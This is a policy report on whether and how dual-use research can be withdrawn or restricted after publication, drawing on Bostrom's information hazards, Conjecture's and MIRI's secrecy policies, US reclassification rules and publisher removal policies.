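# Withdrawing or restricting dual-use research after it has been published

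## What it means to withdraw or restrict published research

Dual-use research produces results that people can use to cause serious harm as well as to do good. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the term first referred to work with both civilian and military applications, and nuclear physics was the classic case. Today it also covers work on pathogens, software flaws and artificial intelligence (AI).

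Most of the debate about dual-use research concerns decisions made before publication, such as whether to fund an experiment or whether a journal should print the result. But people can also discover a danger, or come to see it as more serious, after publication. In 2001, researchers in Australia published an experiment on mousepox, a mouse virus. Some readers thought that it and a related later paper helped in understanding infectious disease, while others saw a possible guide for terrorists. Authors, journals and governments that conclude a work is dangerous only after it is published have fewer options than they had before. A later restriction is any step they take to narrow access to work that has already been public, whatever tool they use.

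### Information hazards and "research of concern"

The usual term for this risk, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition excludes false information, though that can also do harm.

Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which information can be hazardous, and three of them matter here. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard needs no specifics. The thought that fission could drive a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer requires, and sometimes demonstrating that something is possible is enough to set others to work. An attention hazard can come from material that is already public, because someone who wants to do harm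 has many methods to search through, and pointing out the potent ones shortens the search. Bostrom says explicitly that he does not try to weigh these harms against the benefits of information, so his catalogue helps an author recognize hazards but does not settle whether restricting anything is worth it.

Almost any study in the life sciences could count as dual-use, so the term is too broad for a regulator to use. The US government's biosecurity advisory board therefore coined "dual use research of concern" for a small subset. The version that the United States Government (2024) adopted covers life sciences research that experts think has a non-trivial likelihood of yielding something harmful that a person could misuse, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat. The main oversight category was narrower still, covering only listed agents and toxins and nine listed experimental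 outcomes. Neither category includes AI models or attacks on encryption schemes.

RAND's Meselson Center also found the tie to listed agents too limiting. Its *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) borrowed the government's wording for "information hazards of concern" but dropped that tie, because the center's staff also had to judge work such as AI in biology. In the same document, the center recounts that al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, began a biological weapons programme after studying Western biomedical publications. The programme never produced the attack he wanted. The episode is decent evidence that hostile people read journals, but much weaker evidence that removing an article would have stopped them.

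In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced the 2024 policy with a ban on federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in ways that could have serious consequences for society. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from using a limited list of pathogens to judging research by what it could lead to. Those consequences may now include an information hazard. The paragraph on publication, however, covers manuscripts being submitted to journals. Under it, authors should describe their precautions if the journal asks, and editors could consider a stricter review than usual.

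### The instruments

People use "retract", "withdraw" and "take down" loosely, and the differences matter because each instrument does something different to the text.

| Instrument | What happens to the text | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | A journal attaches a notice that the paper is unreliable or improper; the text normally stays readable | Error or misconduct |
| Withdrawal | The author or host takes the published work down | Harm the work could do |
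| Redaction | The author or publisher removes chosen passages, data or methods and leaves the rest public | Harm that particular parts could do |
| Managed access | A custodian gives the work, or its sensitive parts, only to vetted people under stated conditions | Harm that some readers could do |
| Government classification | The state makes the work an official secret and limits it to people it has cleared | Harm to national security |

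Retraction is the familiar measure, but it is meant to address errors, so it is the wrong tool for restricting dangerous research. A retraction warns readers not to rely on a paper, and it works best if they can still see what the paper claimed. A dangerous paper is a problem because readers can rely on it. An editor who retracted a sound paper to remove a hazard would mislead readers about the science and leave the hazardous information available. Usage varies, though. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, writes of companies "retracting" AI products, which this report calls withdrawal.

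Redacting a paper reveals more after publication than before it. In 2013 researchers at California's health department announced a new strain of the bacterium that causes botulism but withheld its genetic data, because nobody knew of an antidote at the time. (Existing antitoxins later proved effective.) No earlier version was in circulation, so readers could learn little from the omission. If a paper is redacted after publication, anyone with an old copy can compare the two versions and see which passages worried the authors.

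Managed access keeps the work in use, but someone has to control who sees it. The AI company Conjecture, for example, sorts its own work into secret (for named individuals), private (for a loosely defined group) and public (for everyone). The editors of *Nature* decided in 2012 that, as a general policy, they would not redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. Philip Campbell of *Nature* told the National Academies that restricting access requires someone to hold the data, someone to set the criteria for seeing it, and any university that receives it to keep it confidential.

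The US government's standard way to restrict federally funded research is to classify it. Under a Reagan-era directive, unclassified research can be reported without restriction unless a statute restricts it. Two lawyers, Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, told the National Academies' committee that commercial export controls can stop applying once a researcher properly releases unrestricted, unclassified results to the public, however sensitive the content. The separate export rules for arms are stricter about material posted online without government approval.

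### What there is to take back

A publication may contain an idea, a written method, a dataset, computer code and the weights of an AI model (the numbers set during training), and some of these are harder to recover than others.

The idea in a paper is the hardest part to withdraw. It fits in a sentence, so readers who understand it can remember it without a copy of the paper and pass it on in words that a search for the original text won't find. People may learn even from a withdrawal notice that the research worked.

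Restricting a written method is more effective than restricting an idea, because people forget steps and quantities. Most would need the document again, unless they are expert enough to work out the steps from the idea. Nobody memorises a large dataset, so if it sits in one repository, closing the repository cuts off everyone who has not yet downloaded it. Anyone who already has it keeps a perfect copy. Code is more likely to have been copied already, because programmers who want to build on someone's work usually start by copying it. Open weights are model weights that a developer publishes so that anyone can download and run the model. Each download is a perfect copy of a finished capability, which runs on the downloader's own machine and which the developer cannot turn off.

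A service that runs on the owner's computers is the easiest to withdraw or restrict, because users send requests and get answers without ever holding the program. The owner can close it, filter it or limit it to certain accounts in an afternoon. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay, more an embarrassment than a dual-use hazard, after one day in 2016, when users had taught it racist and sexist language. Withdrawal was less effective for DeepNude, a program that turned ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes. Its developers stopped offering it shortly after release, but Hagendorff found that people could still use it through various online platforms. Even the owner of a hosted service cannot retract the answers it has already given, or stop a competitor from building the same thing.

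Hagendorff also ranks releases by how much they give a reader, from a bare idea through a paper, training data, a trained model and source code up to a ready-made product. Someone who wants to misuse the research needs more skill when the author shares less. An idea is nearly impossible to take back, but turning it into something harmful may take years of expertise, which partly offsets the problem. A finished tool that people can download is especially difficult to deal with because it is both easy to use and hard to recover.

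### One paper's first month

An invented example shows where the copies come from. A journal has accepted a university group's paper, which includes a method, a dataset and some code. Nobody involved will notice until day 30 that the method could do serious harm.

Some of the content is out before day 1, because the group has shown slides at a workshop and sent drafts to half a dozen colleagues. In a 2004 report quoted by the National Academies, a US committee led by the biologist Gerald Fink warned that informal contacts and conference talks may already have spread much of a manuscript's content by the time its authors submit it.

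On day 1 the authors post a preprint, a version put online before peer review, along with the code and data. The server emails its subscribers, and by evening three hundred people have the file. By day 3 search engines and scholarly indexes have picked up the abstract, some with the full text, and a web archive has saved the page. Within a week eleven programmers have copied the code to their own accounts. On day 8 one of the authors gives a talk, the organisers post the recording, and someone in the audience writes a summary for general readers that is clearer than the paper.

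The journal sends proofs to reporters under an embargo on day 14 and publishes the paper on day 18. A preservation service that libraries pay for then stores the journal version so that it cannot disappear. Real journals do send reporters advance copies. In 2005, reporters already had the proof of a paper on the vulnerability of the milk supply when a letter from a US health official led the publisher to delay publication.

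Around day 25, an AI company's crawler, a program that collects web pages, copies the preprint along with millions of other documents to train a language model. If the authors later delete the page, the company still has its copy. If the company has trained a model by then, whatever the model learned from the paper is spread through its weights, and nobody can simply delete it as they would a passage of text.

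On day 30 an author sees the problem and writes to the preprint server, the journal and the code host. All three could act within hours. The author has to send separate requests to the indexes, the web archive and the workshop organisers, and any of them may refuse. The AI company may not know whether it has the text. Nobody has a list of the people who downloaded the paper, and a request can't make readers forget what they read.

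The authors may still have achieved something, because someone who starts looking on day 31 does not hold any of these copies and has to find one. Friction is the extra time, skill or effort needed to find a copy once the easy ones are gone. Hagendorff uses a related term from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, "ontological friction", for the forces that oppose the flow of information, and thinks that digital technology is steadily weakening them.

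Trying to suppress information can instead make it spread more widely, which is known as the Streisand effect. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, which he describes as a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer. It became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Recall, as a measure, is the share of the harm from a published work that a later restriction averts. If *H* is the harm to expect from the work with no restriction, and *R* the harm to expect with one, then

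recall = (*H* − *R*) / *H*.

Both quantities include harm done before the restriction, so delay lowers the highest achievable recall. Recall is 1 if the restriction averts all the harm, 0 if it changes nothing, and negative if the attention it attracts (the Streisand effect) causes more harm than the added difficulty of access prevents. Recall differs from the share of copies deleted. Deleting ninety-nine of a hundred copies may avert almost no harm if the last one is the top search result. If the people inclined to misuse the work are not persistent, though, deleting only the three obvious copies may avert a good deal.

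People who have considered late restriction hold roughly three views of it. One group thinks publication is final and a later restriction mostly reveals a mistake in the decision to release. Some of them also hold what can be called the evidence norm, treating the restriction itself as evidence that nobody should have released the material. A second group thinks restricting late still reduces harm, because making the work harder to get stops some people even when copies survive. A third group thinks published work should stay open, since the people who defend against a danger need to read about it too. Four questions divide them: how much of a published work anyone can take back out of circulation, whether withdrawing it draws attention to it, whether a later restriction shows that the release was a mistake, and whether a custodian can narrow access to the people who need the work.

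## The view that publication is final and a later restriction reveals a mistake

The fullest written case for treating publication as final is the *Internal Infohazard Policy* of Conjecture, a start-up that worked on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Conjecture published the policy in July 2022, partly so that outsiders could shame it for breaking the rules and partly in the hope that other organisations would adopt something similar.

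Conjecture used "infohazard", short for "information hazard", more narrowly than Bostrom does. It meant information that would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and didn't cover information that was just embarrassing. The company's examples included code, techniques and theories for training AI models faster. They also included the fact that Conjecture was using, or was merely interested in, a training technique that someone else had already published. Staff had to keep this secret because it would draw attention to the technique, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. So even though Conjecture thought publication was final, it believed that what people do with public information afterwards can make it more or less dangerous.

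### EleutherAI's difficulties

Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, had previously worked much more openly. In July 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, an online collective that set out to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 and later released several language models for anyone to download. While Conjecture was still drafting its policy, Leahy said that EleutherAI had run into difficulties with infohazards, and that there are obvious limits to how well anyone can contain information in a public, open-source community.

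He thought EleutherAI had coped well under the circumstances. He denied that it had ever released everything it made, and said it would not, for example, have released a model of unprecedented size. But he believed that information could not be taken back once it had spread, and he wanted Conjecture to decide deliberately what to release. The aim was to give people time to think before they shared something, not to make publishing as hard as possible. Conjecture would hold back its models by default and release some case by case, after consulting alignment researchers outside the company.

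Leahy described no particular incident. His account is reasonable evidence that open groups find it hard to withhold work, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a group tries to withdraw something it has already released.

### The rules

Conjecture classed every project as secret, private or public. The named people with access to a secret project could include outsiders. A private project might be open to Conjecture's staff alone or also to another lab's staff, and the company did not define this group strictly because it could not keep track of every conversation. Staff could discuss a public project with anyone, but they still had to use some discretion. For example, a post on a research forum was public, but that was no reason to email everyone about it. Conjecture told staff to choose secret or public over private where they could.

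The company preferred to assign levels to whole projects and code repositories. Ideas, it admitted, are very hard to keep track of.

Each secret or private project had an access document. For a secret project, it listed everyone who knew about the project and any facts the members had agreed they could share more widely. For a private project, it listed the groups. Conjecture recognised that the document was itself a small security risk, but thought people needed it to coordinate.

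Leahy was the "appointed infohazard coordinator" and had access to every secret and private project. The policy named three colleagues who would succeed him in turn. The coordinator settled doubtful cases and kept track of what the company was working on and what it was deliberately avoiding. If a member of a secret project wanted to add someone, the other members could object, but the coordinator made the final decision and could veto an addition that everyone else supported. Conjecture promised to dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including executives.

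The rules for changing a project's level were stricter in some directions than in others.

| Change | Who had to agree | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a project as secret | The coordinator, who accepted by default | The coordinator had to justify a refusal |
| Secret to private | Every project member and the coordinator | None |
| Private to public | Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders | Members had to consult the outsiders before releasing anything |
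| Public to private | No separate procedure | Staff were to avoid this change |
| Public or private to secret | The coordinator and, in most cases, the project lead | The person proposing it had to make the case; only for particularly sensitive information |

A single member could therefore block a release. Conjecture was still recruiting the outsiders when it published the policy, and it suggested candidates such as the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), an edited version on the company's website, keeps the rules but leaves out the candidates.

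After release, the burden of proof moved from the coordinator to the person requesting secrecy. Someone who wanted to start a project in secret could expect approval, and the coordinator had to explain any refusal. Once a project was public, anyone who wanted to make it secret had to persuade the coordinator. That makes sense if publication is final, because secrecy can achieve much more before release than after it.

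### Thirty people and one secret

Conjecture kept secrets from most of its own staff, and it justified this with a short calculation. Suppose each person in a company of 30 keeps all its secrets with probability *p*. If they succeed or fail independently of one another, the probability that all of them do so is *p* multiplied by itself 30 times:

P(all 30 keep the secrets) = *p*³⁰.

The result is 74 percent if *p* is 99 percent, 21 percent if *p* is 95 percent, and 4 percent if *p* is 90 percent. Conjecture concluded that secrets would leak if it shared them with everyone in the company.

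Conjecture chose the percentages for individuals as illustrative assumptions. The calculation also assumes that lapses are independent, which Conjecture did not mention. Colleagues share habits, software and friends, so if one of them is careless, others probably are too. This clustering makes the chance that nobody leaks higher than the formula gives. If all 30 people either keep the secrets or fail together, the chance is *p*, so 99, 95 or 90 percent. At the opposite extreme, where no two people ever fail together, the 99 percent case gives 70 percent, slightly worse than Conjecture's figure.

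The general lesson still holds after these corrections unless the clustering is extreme. It also explains why Conjecture wanted short lists of names. If each person is 95 percent reliable, the formula gives a 77 percent chance that all five people on a list will be reliable, compared with 21 percent for a list of thirty.

Conjecture applied the calculation only to its own staff, but the result is even more discouraging for published work. In the invented example of a paper's first month, three hundred people had the file by the first evening, and none of them had promised to keep it secret. If each has a 99 percent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them will is about 5 percent.

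The view that publication is final treats one leak as total failure. That is the right test for whether something is still a secret, but it doesn't measure what share of the harm a restriction prevents.

### "No take-back-sies"

Conjecture told staff in its policy, under the heading "No take-back-sies", that they could not take back information once they had made it public, and that they should assume it was "permanently, irreversibly, out there".

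This clause does not ban later restrictions, though it is easy to read it that way. In the same sentence, Conjecture allowed that staff might become more discreet about the information and move it to secret, but they could not rely on the move to work. An employee deciding whether to post something therefore had to plan as though the post would stay up forever.

Treating publication as final is a sound planning assumption, even if it is sometimes false. A few published works probably disappear before anyone who would misuse them has seen them, but an author can't know beforehand that theirs will be one of them. Wrongly assuming that a work is permanent leads to some excess caution, whereas wrongly counting on being able to delete it may do serious harm.

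In the other clause, Conjecture told staff to avoid moving a project from public to private. It reasoned that redacting public information is difficult and that, in the rare case where someone should do it, the information is presumably "infohazardous enough that it should be made secret".

The policy elsewhere gives the example of someone who deletes a dangerous passage from a shared Google document. The editing history still contains the passage, and anyone with the right access can read it there. Redacting published work presents the same problem on a much larger scale.

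Conjecture's other reason needs more explanation, because making something secret seems even harder than making it private once everyone can read it. An access document for a secret project has to name everyone who knows the secret, and nobody can make that list for a published paper. When a private project became secret, staff were supposed to contact everyone with access, if feasible, and have them read the policy. Conjecture described no equivalent step for a public project, presumably because none exists.

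The move to secret makes more sense as a rule about what staff do next. They could stop discussing the project, lock the files they still controlled and keep any further results to a short list of people. These steps could prevent Conjecture from adding to the copies already in circulation, though they would not recover them. Conjecture also warned staff to take care, since a conspicuous restriction can attract attention.

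### A public project that turns dangerous

In one of the policy's practice scenarios, an employee on a public project has an idea for a new line of experiments but worries that some of them might make AI systems more capable. Should the employee go ahead, and is it safe to discuss the idea with colleagues?

Conjecture suggested that the employee first talk privately to the project lead or the coordinator. If they couldn't tell whether the idea was dangerous, they should assume it was. They could then set up a separate secret project to find out, while the original project stayed public. If the experiments proved safe, the team could make them public, and otherwise the new project could stay secret. The team would consider making the original project secret too only if the line of work was dangerous enough, and whoever proposed that would have to argue for it.

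In a variation, the employee thinks the chance of a dangerous result is very small. Conjecture answered that a policy has to be practical and that some small risk always exists. If the idea would also help alignment research, the employee could discuss it without treating it as secret.

Most of the protection in this scenario comes from the separate project, which catches the dangerous idea before anyone outside has heard it, when secrecy can still work. Making the original project secret is a last resort, and would mainly keep readers from following the published work towards the new idea.

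The scenario also shows how a team could have good reason to restrict a project that it had been right to release. Nobody had thought of the dangerous experiments when the team made the original project public, and a later idea changed what the work could lead to.

### The evidence norm

Under Conjecture's clause on moving work from public to private, staff should make published information secret if it is now dangerous enough to restrict. Conjecture did not write that the information should have been secret from the start, or that whoever released it had made a mistake.

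If the material belongs at the secret level today, and its contents haven't changed since publication, then it seems to have belonged there all along. A reader can easily draw this inference, and the evidence norm turns it into a general rule about later restrictions.

The best argument for treating a later restriction as evidence of a mistake is that it makes people more careful before publication, when care can still help. Suppose a team is unsure whether to publish a method. If its members think they can always limit access later, a doubtful release will seem low-risk, and they may approve it without much thought. If they know that a later restriction will count against their decision, they have a reason to settle their doubts first. The norm also helps an organisation learn, since after every restriction it has to go back to the release and ask what the reviewers missed.

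The norm also stops people from using the private level as a remedy. Making a published project private doesn't stop the people the team was worried about from reading the copies they have. Teams are tempted to do it anyway because they can feel that they have acted without having to list names or admit that the information is seriously dangerous. If every restriction counts as a sign of a failed release, going private no longer lets a team avoid that admission, so it has to decide whether the danger justifies a serious effort or whether to leave the work alone.

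This is a good case for the norm as a habit of mind, but a useful habit need not be right in every case. Whether a restriction shows that the release was a mistake depends on what the people who approved the release could have known at the time.

The norm is also in tension with another part of Conjecture's policy. The company distinguished mistakes from deliberate leaks and asked employees to report mistakes as quickly as possible. It promised not to fire anyone for raising a concern in good faith, barring something particularly egregious. People are more likely to report a problem quickly if doing so doesn't mean admitting fault. An organisation that adopted the evidence norm would have to clearly separate judging that a release was probably a mistake from judging that someone deserves blame.

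### What readers objected to

Readers who commented on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* mostly accepted its aims but worried about how it would work in practice. The most detailed criticism came from someone at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong. This commenter disliked the rule that every member must agree before a secret project becomes private, arguing that an organisation that needs to move quickly should not decide by consensus. They thought one person should own the decision, perhaps with a veto for some number of colleagues.

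Another reader pointed out that the unanimity rule gets harder to satisfy as more people learn a secret. By the formula for keeping secrets, if each member independently agrees to open a project with probability 90 percent, a group of three will be unanimous 73 percent of the time and a group of ten only 35 percent. A larger group is also more likely to leak. A widely known secret could therefore be hard to release properly and quite likely to get out anyway, which seems like a flaw in the design.

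The Lightcone commenter expected the outside reviewers to be slow as well, so that a decision that could take days would take months, and suggested asking them to commit to answering within a month or so. The coordinator could also cause delays, so the commenter proposed deadlines, such as a same-day answer on whether staff could share a private project with a particular person, and five working days for the coordinator's opinion on a change of level. Without such deadlines, researchers might put off consulting useful colleagues because getting permission was too much trouble.

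The commenter also worried that Leahy might be the only person who knew every secret. He would then have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with, so at least two people should know everything.

Another objection was that Conjecture had explained how to handle an infohazard but not how to recognise one. Apart from the short list of examples, the policy left that judgement to the project lead and the coordinator. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to apply the evidence norm, because a reviewer can't say that a team should have kept something secret without a standard that the team failed to meet, and the published policy barely provides one.

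### MIRI's choice of nondisclosure by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, adopted a stricter policy four years before Conjecture's. In *2018 Update*, its executive director, Soares (2018), announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal and release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

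MIRI's research at the time aimed at "deconfusion", its term for getting clear about basic concepts such as optimization. Soares thought it very hard to predict where such work would lead, and he illustrated this with two branches of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds to show how large an error could be. It doesn't make computers faster, so an alignment result like it would be safe to spread widely. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to how people discovered modern machine learning, so an alignment result like it might help someone build more powerful AI years later. Since MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of result it had, Soares favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

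His argument supports the view that publication is final, because delaying a release is worth its drawbacks only if the release is hard to undo. MIRI could still publish a withheld result later, choose which groups to share it with, or decide not to develop it. But the argument fits less well with the evidence norm. If even careful researchers can't see where an insight leads, some releases will turn out badly even though no one misjudged what they knew.

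Soares also had reasons that had little to do with danger. He thought that half-finished ideas were of little use to outsiders and that explaining them took time from research. He also reported that researchers had been avoiding ideas whose implications they hadn't yet checked, and that they thought more freely in closed rooms and at retreats. This is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' own impressions. MIRI's decision therefore only partly supports the view that publication is final.

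Soares listed the policy's considerable drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get feedback from outside scientists. Other researchers would have less time to build on anything MIRI released late, and might waste effort rediscovering it. He expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall, but offered no measurements.

A reader who responded in *On MIRI's new research directions* thought MIRI's nondisclosure policy sensible for a group concerned only with research progress, but very bad for outreach and for building the field. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, saw some value in the step, if only because it would produce data about the consequences. Such data may be hard to get. A commenter on Conjecture's policy who asked for a progress report after six months noted that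 the company might not be able to describe how its secrecy was going without leaking something.

### Whether the policies are still in force

MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes nondisclosure by default as the policy for its research overall. By 2024 MIRI had turned towards policy work and outreach, which had been its lowest priority when it stopped publishing. It is unclear whether the 2018 default still applies to any technical results.

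Conjecture's policy was still on the company's website in August 2026, but it probably no longer governs anyone's daily work. In March 2026 Leahy, who had been the coordinator, announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI. Some employees may still be bound to keep the company's secrets, because Conjecture had asked them to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the policy.

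## The view that restricting late still reduces harm

Conjecture told its staff to plan as though anything public would stay public forever, yet it still let them make a published project secret. People who favour late restriction can accept that planning rule, since they agree that nobody can collect every copy of a published work. They think a restriction is still worthwhile if it limits who finds the work from now on and what those people manage to do with it.

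### Why friction matters

The central point comes from the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis, who wrote that "a typical criminal or terrorist is no mastermind", in a comment quoted in a summary of writing on information hazards by the incubator Nonlinear. Such a person may never think of something that an expert finds obvious, but could learn it from someone else's writing. Lewis was answering people who saw little harm in disclosing dangers that a sophisticated attacker would rediscover anyway. His point also applies to work that is already public. If some people can't come up with an idea themselves, making it harder to find will stop some of them.

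Nonlinear's summary warns researchers not to assume that a fact is common knowledge just because they know it and anyone could look it up. Its example is the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, which had long been feasible but happened in a burst once it was publicised. This is good evidence that availability alone doesn't determine how often people misuse something, but weaker evidence for taking documents down, because the copycats needed only the idea, which news coverage had supplied.

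Another argument in the same summary is that discussing public knowledge creates no hazard. Florian Dorner, who annotated the summary, objected that public knowledge comes in different types and degrees, and that a blanket rule makes it too easy to rationalise spreading something obscure. The friction argument depends on Dorner being right about degrees, because a late restriction couldn't achieve anything if every work were either secret or known to everyone.

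A late restriction can still take effect before someone who would misuse the work looks for it. In the invented example of a paper's first month, three hundred people had the file by the first evening, but most would have been researchers who subscribed to the preprint server, and few would have wanted to hurt anyone. Someone who does may not start looking until the next year. Nonlinear's summary also lists information that is harmless today but becomes dangerous after later advances, such as when a difficult laboratory step becomes routine. A custodian who restricts such a work just before the advance, even long after publication, may still act before most of the people who could misuse it get a copy.

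The argument can be put in terms of recall, the share of the harm that a later restriction averts. Let *q* be the share of the expected harm that would come from people who don't yet have the work on the day of the restriction. Let *f* be the fraction of that harm that friction averts. Leaving aside any attention the restriction attracts,

recall = *q* × *f*.

Past readers keep their copies, which lowers *q*, but rarely to zero. Suppose *q* is 90 percent, and of every 100 future readers who would misuse the work, 95 are casual and 5 are determined. Friction makes 80 percent of the casual readers give up, but none of the determined ones. If all 100 would have done equal harm, *f* is 76 percent and recall is 68 percent. If each determined reader would have done fifty times as much harm as a casual one, *f* falls to 22 percent and recall to 20 percent.

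These numbers are only illustrative, but they show a weakness in the argument. Friction may stop most potential misusers, who lack skill and patience, but recall depends on how much harm those people would have done, not on how many there are. A state weapons programme can assign someone to search old archives for a month. Friction probably helps most against harms that many unskilled people could each cause separately, and least against a catastrophe that only a few capable groups could cause. Even so, averting 20 percent of a very large harm may be worth considerable effort.

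Making a work harder to find also matters more when the work is easy to use. An extra afternoon of searching makes little difference to someone who needs three years of laboratory practice to apply a method, but if a program runs as soon as it is downloaded, finding it may be most of the effort.

Lewis also thought that the general idea could sometimes contain most of the danger, because the first insight may be harder to reach than the steps that follow from it. This is a problem for late restriction, since ideas are the hardest part of a work to withdraw. He also accepted that disclosing a secret is much easier than making it secret again. His argument for friction therefore also supports caution before release, and it gives authors no reason to publish in the hope of restricting the work later.

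### What delay can buy

A restriction can help even against people who eventually find a copy, if the delay gives others time to prepare. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan suggested to the National Academies' committee that "slowing down access to dangerous information temporarily" was an alternative to making it freely available immediately. Similarly, the norm in computer security is not to publicise a flaw until a fix exists.

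The same reasoning applies after publication, though less time is left. Suppose someone has published a working attack on a flaw that a software company needs six months to repair. If taking down the obvious copies delays an unskilled attacker by eight months, the company finishes the repair first. A two-week delay would achieve almost nothing unless the company could work much faster.

Other participants at the workshop where Imperiale spoke thought people should put more effort into working out what is dangerous and what regulation or technology can address. They worried about keeping information secret while taking no action against the threat. They also pointed out that other countries now fund and publish research that people could misuse, so one country acting alone may not be able to delay access to it. Delay can still be worthwhile despite these objections, but only if someone is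 using the time to build a defence. Otherwise, the restriction mostly postpones the harm.

An essay in Nonlinear's summary recommends using secrecy rarely and only for short periods. It argues that organisations tend to keep secrets for too long because the gains are easy to see, while the harms build up slowly through lost criticism and worse decisions. Corey Wood, who compiled the summary, called for some scepticism and noted that the essay gave no examples. Still, the warning fits the argument from delay, which supports a restriction only until the defence is ready.

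### The US test for taking information back

The US government has written a version of this view into its secrecy rules. Section 1.7(c) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs reclassification, making information officially secret again after the government has properly declassified it and released it to the public.

The head of the agency must personally approve each reclassification in writing, after the agency has examined the material document by document. The agency must find that reclassification is "required to prevent significant and demonstrable damage to the national security". The order's current wording also sets the condition that "the information may be reasonably recovered without bringing undue attention to the information".

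The agency must also report the decision to the National Security Advisor and to the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification across the government. If the documents are in the National Archives and have been open to the public, the agency head must also notify the Archivist, who suspends access while the director decides whether to approve the agency's decision. If the director rejects it, the agency head can appeal to the president.

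Before 2003, agencies could not reclassify properly released information, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006). A 2003 amendment allowed an agency head or deputy to do so in the interest of national security if the information could reasonably be recovered. The 2009 order took this power away from deputies, raised the standard of damage and added the words about undue attention. The 2006 auditors had found that withdrawing a record could sometimes draw such attention.

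The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification prohibitions and limitations*, which implements this part of the order, defines "reasonably recoverable". The agency must know most of the recipients and be able to contact them, and the information must not spread further. If the public could read a record in an archive or reading room, officials consider how long it was available, how much researchers used it, and whether anyone copied, cited or publicised it. For online material, they consider how many times people accessed it, in what form, and whether anyone copied or publicised it. Release on the internet therefore doesn't automatically rule out reclassification.

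An earlier edition of the Code of Federal Regulations set a stricter recovery test, requiring that "all forms of the information to be reclassified can be retrieved from" the recipients. Under the current rule, officials have to be able to stop further spread but don't have to get every copy back. That is much closer to the friction view, since it implies that a restriction can be worthwhile even while some people still hold the information.

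An invented case shows how the test might work. An agency puts a technical report in a reading room, and four months later an engineer notices that it describes a weakness in a dam. The visitors' log lists nine people, two of whom made copies, and nobody has cited the report. Officials could plausibly pass the test by telephoning all nine. If the agency had posted the report online and four thousand unidentified people had downloaded it, officials would probably fail the test, however dangerous the weakness was.

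After information is reclassified, officials brief the recipients who hold security clearances on their legal duty to protect it. They also brief people without clearances, as far as practicable, on their obligation not to disclose it, and ask them to sign an acknowledgement. The rule has no procedure for seizing their copies, so the agency depends heavily on their cooperation.

A different rule applies to information that someone declassified without authority. Legally, it remains classified, and the agency restores its markings and controls as appropriate. If the National Archives has already made the record public, officials must still consider whether removing it would significantly reduce the harm or draw undue attention. Officials thus consider whether acting late would help both when the original release was authorized and when it was not.

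The order also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals a connection that the separate facts don't. In a limited way, this reflects the idea that information can be less dangerous when it is scattered than when it is in one place.

The order was still in force in 2026. The Congressional Research Service (2025) described it as the source of federal guidance on classification, and its implementing regulation was current in August 2026. In September, Lauren Harper wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that executive orders still governed the classification system almost exclusively, with nuclear weapons information under the Atomic Energy Act as the main exception. A president could therefore rewrite the test without Congress.

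Most academic work cannot be classified. The government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, and the executive order on classification forbids classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security.

### What a publisher will remove

Journals presume the opposite, that a published article should stay where it is. Elsevier's *Article Correction, Retraction and Removal Policy* allows four measures that go beyond a correction or a warning notice. Elsevier uses "withdrawal" for a narrow production matter unrelated to a work's danger.

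| Elsevier's measure | When Elsevier uses it | What a reader can still obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | An early version went online prematurely, or duplicates another article, through an editorial or production error | A page stating that Elsevier withdrew the article |
| Retraction | The findings are unreliable, or the authors broke rules on matters such as plagiarism or research ethics | The whole article as a PDF, with "retracted" on every page |
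| Removal | The article is defamatory or infringes legal rights and retraction is not enough; a court has ordered removal or probably will; or acting on the article might pose a serious health risk | The title and the authors' names |
| Replacement | Acting on the article might pose a serious health risk, and the authors want to correct it | The retracted original, plus a link to the corrected version |

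Of these measures, only removal could take a sound but dangerous article off the journal's site. Elsevier says it rarely does this. It replaces the text with a screen stating that it removed the article for legal reasons, which has the advantage of not revealing the danger to readers. Elsevier's official archive at the National Library of the Netherlands keeps every version, including removed ones.

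Publishers probably did not write the health-risk ground with misuse in mind. A more natural case is an article that gives the wrong dose of a drug, which a doctor might follow. An archived policy from Emerald, another publisher, limited the ground to "false or inaccurate data" that would pose a serious health risk if someone acted on it. Under that wording, accurate instructions for making something dangerous would not qualify.

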